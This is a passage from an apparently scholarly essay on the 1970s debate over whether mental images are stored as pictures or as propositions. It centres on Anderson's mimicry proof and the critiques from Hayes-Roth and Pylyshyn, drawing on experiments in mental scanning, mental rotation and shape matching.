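Kosslyn and colleagues described an experiment that tested a more specific version of the propositional account. In this version, people store an animal's features in a list, with the most strongly associated ones at the top, and activate more of the list when they form a larger image. Claws are more strongly associated with cats than heads are, so people should verify "claws" faster than "head". They verified "claws" faster when they had no instructions to use imagery, but "head" faster when they looked for the feature on an image.

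This is evidence against the account, but the prediction depends on the order in which people activate the items on the list. A propositional theorist could add each part's size to the list and propose that people activate the largest parts first when they form an image, so that they find the head before the claws. The new order is obviously chosen to fit the result, and Kosslyn and colleagues dismissed such rivals as "Rube Goldberg" models. That is a reasonable objection to contrived processes, but it doesn't show that a list of propositions can't produce the observed times.

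### Comparing sizes from memory

Moyer in 1973 and Paivio in 1975 studied how people compare objects from memory. Paivio asked people which of two things, such as a lamp and a zebra, was larger. Some saw only the names, while others saw pictures drawn in their true size ratio. Both groups answered faster when the difference in size was greater. Paivio concluded that people remember size in a continuous, picture-like form rather than as discrete propositions.

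Anderson answered that a proposition can include a quantity. A person might store SIZE(zebra, 130) and SIZE(lamp, 045), with heights in centimeters, and compare the numbers digit by digit from the left. The first digits differ, so the process can stop there. For a zebra of 130 cm and a donkey of 120 cm, it has to go on to the second digit. Numbers that are close together usually share more of their first digits, though there are exceptions, such as 199 and 201. On average, the process therefore takes longer when the sizes are similar.

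A picture theory also needs a comparison process, and some such processes would predict the wrong result. Suppose people imagine two animals side by side and scan from the top of the shorter one to the top of the taller one. A larger difference would then take longer to scan, but Paivio found the opposite. The prediction comes from how the process compares sizes, regardless of whether it works on images or numbers.

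Paivio had included the picture condition to show that people compare remembered objects the same way they compare visible ones. Anderson found it "somewhat disturbing" that the effect was about twice as large with words as with pictures. Even if the two effects had matched perfectly, they would not have settled the format, because the two camps also disagreed about the format that perception produces. If people perceive a zebra by forming a description of it, imagining the zebra could resemble seeing it without involving a picture.

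Anderson found it harder to explain away experiments in which the complexity of shapes affects visual and verbal matching differently. He later used them to argue that parsimony might count against a single format.

### Refutation without identification

The predictions in these experiments depend on the assumed process, but the data don't necessarily identify that process either. Anderson noted that two different transformations can produce the same behavior if encoding and decoding also differ. For instance, one model might encode a tilted letter quickly and then rotate it slowly. Another might turn the letter upright while encoding it, taking longer at larger angles, and need no rotation afterward. If the total times are the same, researchers cannot tell from the responses whether the letter was turned upright during encoding or after it.

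This indeterminacy and the one about formats are not quite symmetrical. Someone who starts with a format can then look for processes to go with it, but choosing a process first already settles much of the format, because specifying a process requires specifying the structure of its inputs and outputs.

Data can still refute a particular combination of format and processes, along with its equivalents. If people had judged letters equally fast at every angle, both models that turn letters 10 degrees at a time would have failed, but both formats would have remained possible in the models that turn letters through the whole angle at once.

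Anderson therefore thought his argument still left psychologists something to test. In his view, no explicit model, pictorial or propositional, came close to accounting for the existing results on imagery. He thought building one that did was more worthwhile than deciding between pictures and propositions.

### Prediction and later adjustment

Imagery theorists could reply that their theory had predicted these results, while propositional theorists changed theirs afterward to fit. Anderson doubted that the difference was as large as it looked. He said people often "intuit" that a result follows from a format without deriving it. When they do derive it, they rely on assumptions about processes, so a successful prediction supports the format and those assumptions together. He also thought that modifying a theory was usually the sensible response to a failed prediction, because every theory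 of the time was bound to be wrong in many ways. He would abandon a theory only for one that explained the data much more simply.

Kosslyn's research on mental scanning is a good test of this answer. In 1973 he found that people who focused on one part of an imagined object took longer to find parts that were farther away. A propositional theorist could explain this without appealing to distance. If more parts lay between the two parts, a process would have to follow more links through a network of propositions.

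Kosslyn and colleagues described how Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser separated the two explanations in 1978. People memorized a map of an island with seven objects, which gave 21 distances between pairs, each at least half a centimeter longer than the next shortest. They imagined the map, focused on one object, and scanned to another when they heard its name. Scanning took longer over greater distances. Distance had no effect in another group, who only had to decide whether the named object was on the map and didn't have to use the image. In a separate experiment, response times increased independently with distance and with the number of letters in between. The number of links therefore could not explain the whole effect.

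Propositional theorists could change the process again. The scanning model in Peebles's 2019 paper stores locations as coordinates and moves a point step by step toward its destination. It accounts for about 97 percent of the variation in the average times from the island experiment. But Peebles designed it about forty years after the results appeared, and he allowed larger steps for longer distances.

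Kosslyn deserves more credit for his prediction than Anderson's answer suggests. He committed to a scanning process before he saw the times, so the experiment could easily have shown him wrong. A theorist who adjusts a process afterward takes less risk. The credit still goes to the combination of a spatial image and a process that scans it at a steady rate. Had Kosslyn assumed a process that could reach any part of the image directly, as a computer can read any cell of an array, he would have predicted no effect of distance.

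Kosslyn and colleagues also argued that picture theories had led researchers to new results, while rival theories had not. Someone who uses Anderson's method to copy a picture theory also gets all of its future predictions, but only after an imagery theorist has worked out the processes. That is a good reason for a researcher to think in terms of pictures, even if the resulting data can't show that the mind stores pictures.

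## Physiology, parsimony and efficiency as further tests of format

Anderson's proof covers only behavioral data. He thought behavior might still identify a format if other evidence first narrowed the range of acceptable theories, and he considered three kinds: observations of the brain, the simplicity of a theory as a whole, and the efficiency of the mind it describes.

### Looking into the brain

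Anderson agreed that the dispute would seem settled if someone could open the brain and watch it working on pictures or on propositions. He imagined a researcher finding a grid of data on the brain's surface that matched a picture of an object. A determined skeptic could attribute the grid to some other cause, just as Anderson's program could report picture-like images from a store of propositions. But Anderson considered this much skepticism unacceptable. Everyone, including scientists, assumes that an object has the structure it appears to have unless there is a reason for doubt, as with a stick that looks bent in water. The researcher would be observing the representation directly, unlike a person who reports an image.

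Even seeing a grid in the brain would not show that any process uses it. Anderson spoke of seeing the brain "operating on pictures", which would show such use, but an operation is much harder to see than a pattern. This is true even in artificial neural networks, where researchers can read out all the internal states.

Anderson's serious objection was that nobody had found anything like direct evidence of pictures or propositions in the brain. He thought such evidence was possible in principle but unlikely. The available evidence was indirect, and he thought using it tended to require "more perilous chains of inferences" than using behavioral evidence.

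Most of the physiological evidence for imagery concerned the two hemispheres of the brain. The right seemed better at spatial tasks and the left at language and analysis. Some of this evidence came from patients who had lost particular abilities after damage to one hemisphere, and some from split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. Other experiments measured how quickly people performed tasks when the material appeared to the left or right of the point they were looking at. Material on either side goes first to the opposite hemisphere. People did better on visual tasks when the material was on the left and on verbal tasks when it was on the right.

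Anderson offered two explanations for the differences between the hemispheres that do not require the right to store pictures and the left to store words. Both hemispheres could store propositions, with those about visual material on the right and those about verbal material on the left. Or, as he and Bower had suggested in 1973, the hemispheres could hold different procedures that work on propositions.

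In a 1975 experiment by Patterson and Bradshaw, people memorized faces and then compared test faces with them. When the faces were easy to tell apart, people did better with test faces shown on the left, which go to the right hemisphere. When the faces were hard to tell apart, they did better with those shown on the right. They had learned the faces in the same way for both tasks. Anderson took this as evidence that the hemispheres differ in the operations they perform, with the right comparing faces as wholes and the left analyzing them. If so, he said, differences between the hemispheres are not evidence about format.

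This reading is plausible, but people who learned the faces in the same way may not have stored them in only one format. They might have stored each face as both a picture and a description, and used whichever suited the task. The experiment is better evidence against the simple idea that the right hemisphere handles whatever is visual, since faces are visual in both tasks. Other findings also count against it. Polich cites experiments in which people responded faster to faces shown to the right hemisphere, but notes that researchers generally found no difference in accuracy between the hemispheres when people identified squares, circles or outlines of common objects.

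A later experiment, described in *Upright or inverted, entire or exploded* (2015), shows how hard it can be to draw a conclusion from such data. People saw a famous face in the center of a screen and then another to one side. The right hemisphere was better at matching them only when the two images were identical, not when they were different images of the same person. Yet electrical recordings from the right side of the brain were similar in both cases.

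Brain imaging has since let researchers see which areas are active when people imagine or misperceive things. According to *Flowers in the Attic* (2020), an article about how people detect meaning in visual noise, seeing illusory faces seems to involve substantially the same brain areas as seeing real ones, and many aspects of imagination overlap similarly with perception. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn questioned whether biological evidence deserves privileged status in the dispute and denied that images are two-dimensional displays laid out like the retina. Both camps had already proposed that imagery and perception share a format, so shared areas are compatible with either position.

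### One set of laws or two

Parsimony, the second criterion, is a preference for theories that need fewer separate assumptions. Anderson called it "an unfortunately subjective concept". He treated plausibility as an extension of parsimony, because a plausible theory remains simple when combined with what people already believe about nature and the mind.

A theory with a single propositional code is initially more parsimonious, because one set of psychological laws can cover all information, whether it came from a picture or a sentence. But if visual and verbal material turned out to follow different laws, the theory's supporters would have to explain why the source of the information still matters after the mind has converted everything into the same kind of statement. Two codes, each with its own laws, would then be the simpler explanation.

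No single finding could settle this, because the proof shows that a propositional theory can accommodate it. For instance, a theorist could say that the mind checks whether a proposition has visual or verbal content and processes it accordingly. In a footnote, Anderson noted that this can be fairly plausible in a production system, a program made of rules that apply only under certain conditions, because some rules could require visual content. But he thought a theory that relied on many such exceptions would become implausible.

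Anderson's own experiments favored a single code. He and Paulson had studied interference, in which learning one thing makes another harder to remember. They found that the same principles applied to faces and verbal descriptions, that the effects might be of similar size, and that faces and descriptions interfered with each other.

Other researchers had often found more interference between two sets of material when people saw both, or heard both, than when they saw one and heard the other. This suggests separate codes, but Anderson argued that the content of the material might explain the difference. Propositions about two visible objects may overlap because they both include color, shape and size, while propositions about something seen and something heard would tend to overlap less. The effect was strongest soon after learning, which fits this explanation if people forget surface details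 quickly. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had noted the same possibility, although they supported imagery.

The answer is reasonable, but a theorist who can always attribute a difference to content will have trouble finding any difference that counts against a single code. The results with Paulson are open to the opposite doubt, because two formats could show the same interference if the processes that retrieve information from them had the same limits. Hayes-Roth also rejected the starting premise that propositional descriptions are parsimonious models, listing it among Anderson's fallacies.

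Anderson was not confident that this research would succeed. Psychologists had tried to find out whether people retain sights and sounds for different lengths of time, but people's strategies for rehearsing the material were too complex to allow a simple answer. Allen Newell had argued in 1973 that the mind is too interactive for psychologists to study it one simple question at a time, and Anderson feared that research on format would confirm this.

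### Polygons with up to 24 points

Anderson thought the most promising evidence for different laws came from experiments on complexity. Nielson and Smith had found that a face's complexity didn't affect people who had learned to recognize faces as wholes, but did affect people who had learned them as strings of words. In 1976, Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny found that people recognized the most complex random polygons, with 24 points, as quickly as the simplest, with 6.

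This seemed to show that people can match any amount of visual detail at once. Anderson was skeptical, because he knew of no device that could do this without slowing down at some level of complexity. A system with many processors might appear to have no limit as long as some were idle, but harder problems would eventually use them all. People might also take in less of a complex shape than of a simple one.

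Cooper and Podgorny had tried to exclude this last possibility by counting errors. Their distractors, the shapes that people were supposed to reject, were copies of the target polygon with some of the points moved. People made no more errors with complex polygons than with simple ones, which suggested that they examined both equally carefully. But the distractors for complex polygons had more points moved, apparently because Cooper and Podgorny had made all the distractors equal in rated similarity to their targets. Anderson objected that people could therefore detect the change while remembering a smaller share of a complex polygon.

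Some made-up numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose one point moves in a polygon with 6 points, and four move in a polygon with 24. A person who remembers any three points of the simple polygon has a 50 percent chance of remembering the one that moved. A person who remembers any four points of the complex polygon has about a 54 percent chance of remembering at least one that moved. They are about equally accurate, although one knows half of the shape and the other a sixth. If only one of the 24 points had moved, the second person would have had a 17 percent chance of remembering it.

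Anderson proposed making the distractors by moving the same number of points by the same amount in every polygon. Complex distractors would then look more like their targets, and Cooper and Podgorny had already found that people make more errors when distractors are more similar to the targets. He therefore expected people to do worse with complex polygons.

In the dispute about mental rotation, Pylyshyn argued in 1979 that if people rotate an image as a whole, the figure's complexity should not affect how fast they rotate it, but he found fairly strong effects of complexity in his own experiments. Cooper and Podgorny had found no effect with their polygons. Yuille and Steiger (1982), in *Nonholistic processing in mental rotation*, suggested that this was because a complex polygon has distinctive features, and people may need to compare only one of them.

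Yuille and Steiger tested this idea with drawings of three-dimensional block figures. People had to decide whether two figures were the same or mirror images, and the bottom half of each figure contained enough information to decide. When one group was told about this shortcut, its estimated rotation speed rose from about 60 to 143 degrees per second. A group that didn't know about it improved only from about 72 to 88. In another experiment, Yuille and Steiger used larger figures and twisted a segment of some of them so that people could no longer rely on one part. The same 16 people averaged about 112 degrees per second without the twisted figures and 64 with them.

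Forster and colleagues (1996), in *Mental-Rotation Effect*, found that the effect of angle depends on how difficult the comparison is. Pairs of polygons that were hard to tell apart produced a reliable rotation effect, even when they weren't mirror images.

These experiments make it less likely that visual matching has no limits, so they weaken the case against a single-code theory. But they don't show that visual and verbal matching slow down in the same way as the material becomes more complex, which such a theory would predict.

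### Lists, arrays and strings

Anderson's third criterion was efficiency. He assumed that the mind works about as efficiently as it can, so a theory should not describe it as wasting effort. Efficiency is hard to measure without knowing how the brain carries out its operations. Anderson and Kline had suggested in 1977 that psychologists could instead measure the efficiency of a computer program that simulates the theory, but Anderson didn't expect general agreement on this. He relied on the looser principle that well-designed systems have special formats for the kinds of information they often process.

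His example was INTERLISP, an advanced programming language of the time. The original LISP stored information only in lists, which are useful for symbolic structures such as propositions. INTERLISP also had arrays, which suit information organized by dimensions, such as pictures, and some support for strings, which suit sequences such as words. A list can hold the same information as an array or a string, but working with it takes much longer. For instance, if a program stores a 100×100 grid as a list of rows, it has to step past 79 rows and then 59 cells to reach the 60th cell of the 80th row. With an array, it can calculate the cell's location and go straight to it.

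People have to process spatial information, sequences of words and abstract facts. Anderson inferred that a separate code for each, with ways of translating between them, would have given people a strong survival advantage. He found this argument for three codes "quite compelling", although he recognized that a single code would be more parsimonious.

Considering efficiency also made the polygon experiment stronger evidence against a single propositional code. Suppose that complexity slows verbal matching but not visual matching. A theory with one propositional code can reproduce this result, but only if the mind has a fast process that works on all propositions and doesn't use it fully on verbal ones. Anderson called this assumption "outrageously inefficient". He recommended more experiments comparing processing speeds for different kinds of material, though he allowed that the speeds might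 turn out to be remarkably similar.

As with the map and the chart, however, which format is more efficient depends on the device, and nobody knew whether the brain could go straight to a location in memory as a computer does. The count of three codes also depends on how one sorts information. Someone who treated faces or melodies as separate kinds could use the same argument for four or five codes, so the argument supports some specialization better than it supports exactly three codes.

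### Counting formats and describing them

Anderson concluded that parsimony and efficiency might show that the mind uses different representations, but "without deciding how they are different". Evidence for two codes wouldn't show that one was pictorial and the other verbal, and evidence for a single abstract code wouldn't show that it was propositional. He thought researchers had to know which processes work on a code before they could describe it by what it does efficiently. They might be able to show that there are two codes just by showing that the same processes, running at the same speeds on one code, cannot account for both kinds of material.

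But counting formats also depends on assumptions about processes. If visual and verbal material follow different laws, the mind may have two formats, or it may apply two sets of processes to one format, which is how Anderson explained the differences between the hemispheres. His argument from efficiency rules out the second explanation only if the fast process for visual material would also work on verbal material. If comparing shapes and comparing sentences require different operations, a difference in speed doesn't show that there are two formats.

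Parsimony might help determine the format of mental codes, as well as whether there are one or two. Anderson was willing to reject a single-code theory that needed too many special rules. By the same standard, if the simplest way for a propositional theory to mimic a picture theory were to redraw the picture at every step, parsimony would favor pictures over propositions.

Whether researchers can count mental codes without describing them depends on what a format is. According to Waszek, the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon thought that computational properties, the kinds of processing a format makes easier, could completely characterize it. Simon therefore expected experiments to resolve the imagery dispute. Kozak (2021) likewise explains differences between formats as differences in information processing. On such a view, researchers who discover two codes by finding that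 they make different operations easy have already learned something about what each code is like. Anderson could reply that ease also depends on the processes, and Simon noted that basic operations take different times in different realizations, so formats with the same information need not be computationally equivalent. Anderson's distinction between counting codes and describing them therefore requires a format to be more than the operations it makes easy, as he took an array of cells to be.

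## Hayes-Roth's case that the proof does not support its conclusion

Frederick Hayes-Roth did not dispute that Anderson had proved a theorem. He objected that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, issued his critique in 1978, and *Psychological Review* published it the following year. Hayes-Roth attributed five mistaken beliefs to Anderson:

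- Behavioral data cannot distinguish alternative models.
- An invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories.
- Propositional models deserve as much credence as image models if they can account for the same data.
- Propositional descriptions make parsimonious models.
- Image models cannot support research until someone makes them explicit.

Hayes-Roth also claimed that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that such differences apparently characterize analog models of imagery. Anderson answered Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn together in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), in the same volume of the journal. Anderson's 1978 report already bears on all five of Hayes-Roth's points and states several of them more cautiously than Hayes-Roth does.

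The belief about the invertible function matters most, because the copying recipe depends on it.

### Two arrays with one description

Anderson's condition requires a mapping f whose inverse recovers the original model's state from the copy's state. A 2×2 grid shows how this can fail. Suppose a picture model stores the whole grid, while a description model stores only the number of filled cells in each row. The grid can be filled in 16 ways, but there are only nine descriptions, so some grids must share a description.

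Two of the arrays that share a description are diagonals. In the task shown in the table, a person briefly sees a diagonal and then has to say whether it runs down or up from left to right.

| Array | Description | Picture model's answer | Description model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 01 | 1 filled cell in each row | Down | Down |
| 01 / 10 | 1 filled cell in each row | Up | Down |

The description model could answer "up" instead, but it would then be wrong about the first array. If it guesses, answering "down" with probability p, it is right about the first array with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy across the two arrays is one half for any value of p. A slower or more sophisticated process can't improve on this, because both arrays put the model in the same state and no later step can separate them.

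Anderson's general method for building f doesn't prevent this failure. He assumed that both encodings are primitive recursive, and he wrote in a footnote that f would therefore have a computable inverse "under very minimal assumptions". Copying a grid and counting its filled cells are both primitive recursive, but f⁻¹ can return only one array for "1 filled cell in each row". If it returns 10 / 01, it is wrong whenever the person saw 01 / 10. The assumption therefore makes the inverse computable without ensuring that it recovers the right state. It can do so only if the copy's encoding also distinguishes every pair of stimuli that the original distinguishes.

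Anderson stated this requirement himself but assumed that pictures and propositions could meet it. Hayes-Roth was right to treat the existence of the invertible function as an assumption that needs its own defense, because the theorem does not show that such a function exists for the theories psychologists actually held.

### Theories that people held and theories that someone could build

The actual theories probably differed in what information they said a representation contains. Pylyshyn's descriptions could record which objects were in a scene without recording their locations, whereas a picture-like image has to put each object somewhere. If the two theories predict different answers to a question about location, an experiment can decide between them.

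Anderson's own example of the letter R shows that omitting a few details can make a theory false. Without the five statements about directions, his list of statements describing the letter would be the same for an upright R and its mirror image. The theory would then wrongly predict that people can only guess whether a letter is normal or reversed.

The map and the distance chart of Kosslyn and Pomerantz also differ in this way. They called the two formats isomorphic, meaning that either could be generated from the other. Anderson observed that this isn't quite true, because the chart doesn't show which cities lie to the north. It also doesn't distinguish a map from its mirror image, since reflection leaves every distance unchanged. Someone with only the chart could calculate the length of a flight through three cities, but couldn't say whether the plane turns left or right at the second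 one.

These cases count against Anderson's statement that experiments can test a format only together with its processes. Anderson includes the encoding in the theory of representation. If a proposed encoding assigns the same state to two stimuli that people can reliably tell apart from memory, that theory fails for every possible T and D, and an experimenter can reject it without knowing anything about those processes.

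The reverse result is less informative. If people could not tell the two diagonals apart, either the description model or a picture model whose decoding ignored the columns would explain the failure. Accurate performance can therefore rule out a format that holds too little information, but poor performance may only mean that people don't use all the information the format holds.

A narrower form of Anderson's conclusion still holds. He claimed that for any picture theory, someone could construct a propositional theory that matched it, which does not require that an existing propositional theory already match it. A theorist whose propositional theory fails on the diagonals can add the statement "the filled cell in the top row is on the left", or replace the description with four statements, one for each cell. The new theory gives the right answers and is still propositional. The experiment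 would have shown that the mind keeps information about columns, but not whether it keeps that information in an array.

Pictures can lose information too. On a coarse grid, lines at 63 and 64 degrees may fill the same cells, while a list that gives angles as numbers distinguishes them. Anderson made a similar point about templates, which are stored patterns that a program overlays on new patterns to check for a match. When objects differ in details too fine for the template's grid, the program makes errors unless it computes a finer grid. What a model can distinguish depends on how much detail its author includes, which can be a lot or a little in either format.

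The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers from the proof that the picture and propositional theories of the 1970s were equivalent. However, a determined theorist could still build a theory in one format that predicts the same behavior as a theory in the other.

### Qualitative differences and analog images

Hayes-Roth's positive claim went beyond particular theories to the effects of representation itself. Anderson had written that a theory of internal states alone implies "virtually nothing" about behavior. He explained in a footnote that he wrote "virtually" because some tasks are logically impossible for any system, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. He said these limits can't help anyone choose between representations because they apply to all of them.

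But some limits apply to one format and not to another. A system whose only memory is a single 2×2 grid has 16 states. If an experimenter teaches people 17 patterns and a different response to each, no process can make that system answer correctly every time, but a 3×3 grid has enough states to do so. The number of states therefore limits a system's performance whatever processes it uses. This is a qualitative difference in Hayes-Roth's sense, at least if "qualitative" includes whether a system can do a task at all.

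Such a difference is harder to show for analog models. An analog representation uses a quantity that varies with the thing it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. In an analog model of rotation, the image passes through every angle between its starting position and upright. Anderson's reply to Paivio, that a proposition can contain a number, applies here too.

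If an analog quantity could take infinitely many values and the mind could use all of them, no finite set of descriptions could match it. Anderson rejected the belief that analog processes provide unlimited information. A system can respond only to differences it can detect, so each analog process supplies limited information. For example, suppose an internal length can vary from 0 to 100 mm and the system cannot detect differences smaller than 1 mm. About 100 values then cover everything that could affect a response, and seven binary digits are enough to store any one of them. Real detection is more gradual, because a system tends to notice larger differences more often. A discrete copy would need finer steps to reproduce this, but it could come as close as any experiment can measure.

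Errors might also reveal an analog format. A small disturbance to an analog record, such as the height of a mercury column, changes the reading only slightly, whereas a single wrong digit can change a stored height of 130 cm to 930 cm. If people's mistakes about size are nearly always small, that is evidence against a model that stores sizes as digits and loses digits at random. But a propositional theorist could keep the same proposition and change the process, by assuming that each retrieval adds a small random amount to the number.

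Formats can also differ greatly and still lead to the same answer. Herbert Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* describes establishing that two lines in a figure cross by proving a theorem, by solving a pair of equations, or by drawing the lines and looking. Hayes-Roth was right that representation can affect performance qualitatively, as a format with too few states shows. But being analog produces such an effect only if something prevents a discrete format from holding the same distinctions or its processes from using them in the same way.

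### Equal fit and equal credence

Hayes-Roth is correct, as a matter of probability, that matching the data doesn't make a copy of a model as credible as the original. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after an experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the theories gave to the result. If two models predict every result with the same probability, that ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. Someone who began by thinking the picture model four times as likely as its copy will still think so after any number of experiments.

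The same rule limits what an imagery theorist can gain from the objection. The data did not support the preference for pictures, so the fourfold advantage must come from something other than the data. Anderson didn't rely on equal credence, since he preferred his propositional model of letter rotation to the picture model, though he called this a subjective estimate.

The comparison changes if theorists commit to predictions before an experiment. Suppose an imagery theorist puts the chance that response times will rise with angle at 80 percent, and a propositional theorist puts it at 40 percent. If the times rise, the result favors the imagery theory by two to one. The propositional theorist can then adopt a process of small steps and match the data exactly, but the imagery theory keeps its advantage because the propositional theory had also allowed the opposite result.

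Anderson could ask where the 80 percent came from. Nothing about an array requires small steps, as his discussion of rotation showed. In discussing comparisons of remembered size, he said the reason to expect the effect came from earlier findings about perception. Propositional theorists could have used the same findings, since they also believed that imagery and perception share a format. If both sides had done so, they would have given the result about the same probability. Hayes-Roth's objection is therefore strongest where imagery theorists made a prediction and their rivals did not, as with Kosslyn's scanning experiments.

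Parsimony could provide the unequal starting odds, but Hayes-Roth denied that it favored propositions. Anderson had said that the proof "establishes nothing, one way or the other" about which format allows the simpler model. When he gave a single code an initial advantage, he counted the codes but not the work of producing them. His propositional model of letter rotation needs a program to find the lines, while the picture model has to move every filled cell to rotate the letter. Hayes-Roth was right that a single propositional code is not automatically simpler, but Anderson's more careful position, that experiments might show whether it is, remains reasonable.

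### Research with an incomplete theory

The fifth view Hayes-Roth attacks is stronger than the one Anderson expressed. Anderson complained that imagery theorists lacked an explicit account of images, but he didn't conclude that their work was useless. When Pylyshyn called the picture metaphor misleading, Anderson replied that this was an open question, and that the results on scanning and rotation suggested the metaphor led "in quite fruitful paths".

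The history supports Hayes-Roth against that stronger view. Kosslyn published his first results on scanning and on small images two to four years before his program with Shwartz, which Anderson considered the most concrete theory by any imagery theorist. The vague idea that people scan something spatial was enough to suggest an experiment and a likely result, but not to settle the format. Until a theorist specifies the states and the encoding, nobody can check whether a propositional model preserves the same distinctions, and a critic can't show that the image theory is wrong rather than incomplete.

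### Who sets the limits on a theory

Whether behavior can distinguish between models depends on which models are allowed. Anderson accepted that data can refute particular models, but he thought each format allowed so many models that one would always fit the data. In his view, experiments that seemed to decide between pictures and propositions relied on implicit "ground rules" about how far a theorist could change a theory. He complained that these rules varied over time and between researchers, and he saw no compelling reason to accept them.

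A rule that restricts every theory in a family can make the whole family testable. If propositional theorists agree that a description contains only what a person noticed, they cannot rescue a failed prediction about the diagonals by saying that the description lists every cell. If imagery theorists agree that an image must move through intermediate positions, they cannot explain flat response times by saying that the imagined array turns all at once. Hayes-Roth could then say that behavior distinguishes the two kinds of theory. Anderson had already granted that it might, if someone could justify such restrictions.

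Their remaining disagreement is about that justification. If theorists adopt a rule only because it matches their idea of a picture or a proposition, the rule tests that idea as they have defined it, and someone else can keep the format and avoid the test by changing the definition. A rule with independent support would be harder to avoid, because rejecting it would also mean giving up whatever else it explains.

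## Pylyshyn's case that the indeterminacy is ordinary

Zenon Pylyshyn believed that psychologists could justify such rules by finding out which basic operations the mind has. In *Validating Computational Models* (*Psychological Review*, 1979), he criticized Anderson's argument and argued that behavior underdetermines computational models only in the way that data underdetermine every scientific theory. If he was right, psychologists who want to know the format of mental images need better evidence, and Anderson's proof gives them no special reason to stop looking for it.

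Both men thought psychologists have to study a format together with its processes, and Anderson quoted Pylyshyn in support. But Pylyshyn wanted independent limits on the processes, so that theorists could not change them at will to save a format.

Anderson's joint reply to his critics, *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery*, did not end the disagreement. Nine years later, Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, still cited Anderson's 1978 article as an example of confusing what a process does with how it does it. He distinguished what a theory claims from how anyone could test it. The claim that people store pictures can be true or false even if nobody has yet invented an experiment that would settle it. He called claims of indeterminacy "inherently boring" and compared those who make them to a crank who insists that nobody can tell whether the earth is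 round or flat.

The comparison is unfair to Anderson because he showed how to build a rival theory that makes the same predictions, while the crank has no flat-earth theory that predicts everything the round-earth theory does. Pylyshyn had a stronger argument when he followed the linguist Noam Chomsky in objecting to talk of "all possible evidence", because nobody can list in advance which observations will turn out to matter. This objection doesn't affect Anderson's proof, which covers only responses and their timing, but it does count against concluding from the proof that the format of images will remain unknown forever.

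### Two routes to the same number

Pylyshyn's case depends on distinguishing two ways models can be equivalent. Two models are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations.

In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller takes an example from Flanagan. A computer returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged but returns 126 for 6. A direct procedure calculates (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and adds n. The product is zero for the first five numbers and 120 for 6. A roundabout procedure calculates the same product, doubles n, subtracts n from the doubled value, and adds the result to the product.

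| Step for n = 6 | Direct procedure | Roundabout procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product = 120 | Product = 120 |
| 2 | 120 + 6 = 126 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| 3 | | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| 4 | | 120 + 6 = 126 |

Both procedures return the same output for every input, including 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. They are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Flanagan thought both should count as genuine explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller disagreed because the procedures are incompatible hypotheses about the states the computer passes through. He is right about that computer, since its memory either holds a 12 at some point during the computation or doesn't.

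Buller replied that the brain may not be economical, so the direct procedure's simplicity may not be a good reason to choose it. In a 1966 experiment by Sternberg, people saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. Buller inferred that people search the whole list even after they have found the digit. Other models, including some that check all the digits in parallel, can predict similar times, so the experiment is weaker evidence of inefficiency than he suggests. It is still a reason for caution about Anderson's assumption that the mind works about as efficiently as it can.

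Buller and Pylyshyn define strong equivalence differently, which matters for Anderson's proof. Buller requires each intermediate state of one procedure to correspond to exactly one state of the other, and both procedures to move between corresponding states. Anderson's copies can meet this requirement, as the two models of the L-shaped figures do. Pylyshyn also requires the same data structures and basic operations. By his definition, a model that turns grids and a model that subtracts angles are not strongly equivalent, even if their steps match.

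Pylyshyn needs the stricter definition, because otherwise a picture model and its propositional copy could count as equivalent in every respect he cares about. He also explains what it would take for a format to be physically real. Suppose a theory attributes the stored statement "A and B" to someone, and let F be the mapping from symbols to physical properties of the brain. The form of the statement is real only if the brain has the properties F(A) and F(B), and some physical relation between them plays the role of "and". For "(A and B) and C", the same rule applies twice. A brain that stored "A and B" as a single state without parts might behave the same way, but the theory would be wrong about the form of what that brain stored.

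Pylyshyn contrasted theories of mental format with astronomy. Physicists can write the laws of planetary motion in Newton's form or in Hamilton's later form, and they don't argue about which is correct, because nobody thinks a planet contains equations. A theory of format, however, makes a claim about what is inside the head.

### Evidence about intermediate steps

Psychologists need a way to detect strong equivalence, which its definition doesn't provide. According to Buller, Pylyshyn expected most of the evidence to come from the relative difficulty of different problems, which he called relative complexity evidence. A psychologist ranks problems by people's solution times or error rates, ranks them again by how many steps a model needs, and rejects the model if the rankings disagree.

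A child's addition shows how this could work. One procedure counts up from the first number, so 2 + 7 takes seven counts and 7 + 2 takes two. Another counts up from the larger number and takes two counts for either sum. Both give 9, but 2 + 7 should be harder than 7 + 2 only if the child starts from the first number. The method can't separate Flanagan's procedures so easily, because the detour through 12 adds two steps for every input. Both procedures therefore rank the inputs in the same order of difficulty, unless doubling and subtracting are themselves harder with larger numbers.

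Pylyshyn also wanted evidence about the intermediate states themselves, mostly from people thinking aloud while solving a problem. Buller doubted these reports were reliable. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson found that people in experiments often failed to report what had influenced their answers. People who had only read a description of the experiment predicted the same thoughts the participants reported, which suggests that the participants were guessing too. Ericsson and Simon answered in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to while they deliberate.

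Buller's other objection holds even if the reports are accurate. Someone may notice that a rule of logic applies to two lines of a proof, but many smaller steps outside awareness lead to that noticing, and different sequences of steps could produce it. Similarly, a person who reports turning a mental image of a letter until it was upright hasn't revealed whether the turning moved filled cells or changed a number.

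That leaves errors and response times. Buller set errors aside because he was comparing theories that already predict all of people's answers, including the wrong ones. Anderson's copies meet this assumption, though real theories often don't because they predict different mistakes. The copies also match the response times of the models they copy, so by the same reasoning response times can't distinguish the copies from those models either.

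### How long a step takes

Also, a model that lists steps does not predict response times until someone specifies how long each step takes. The table gives made-up numbers for two theories that disagree about which of two problems needs more steps.

| Theory | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
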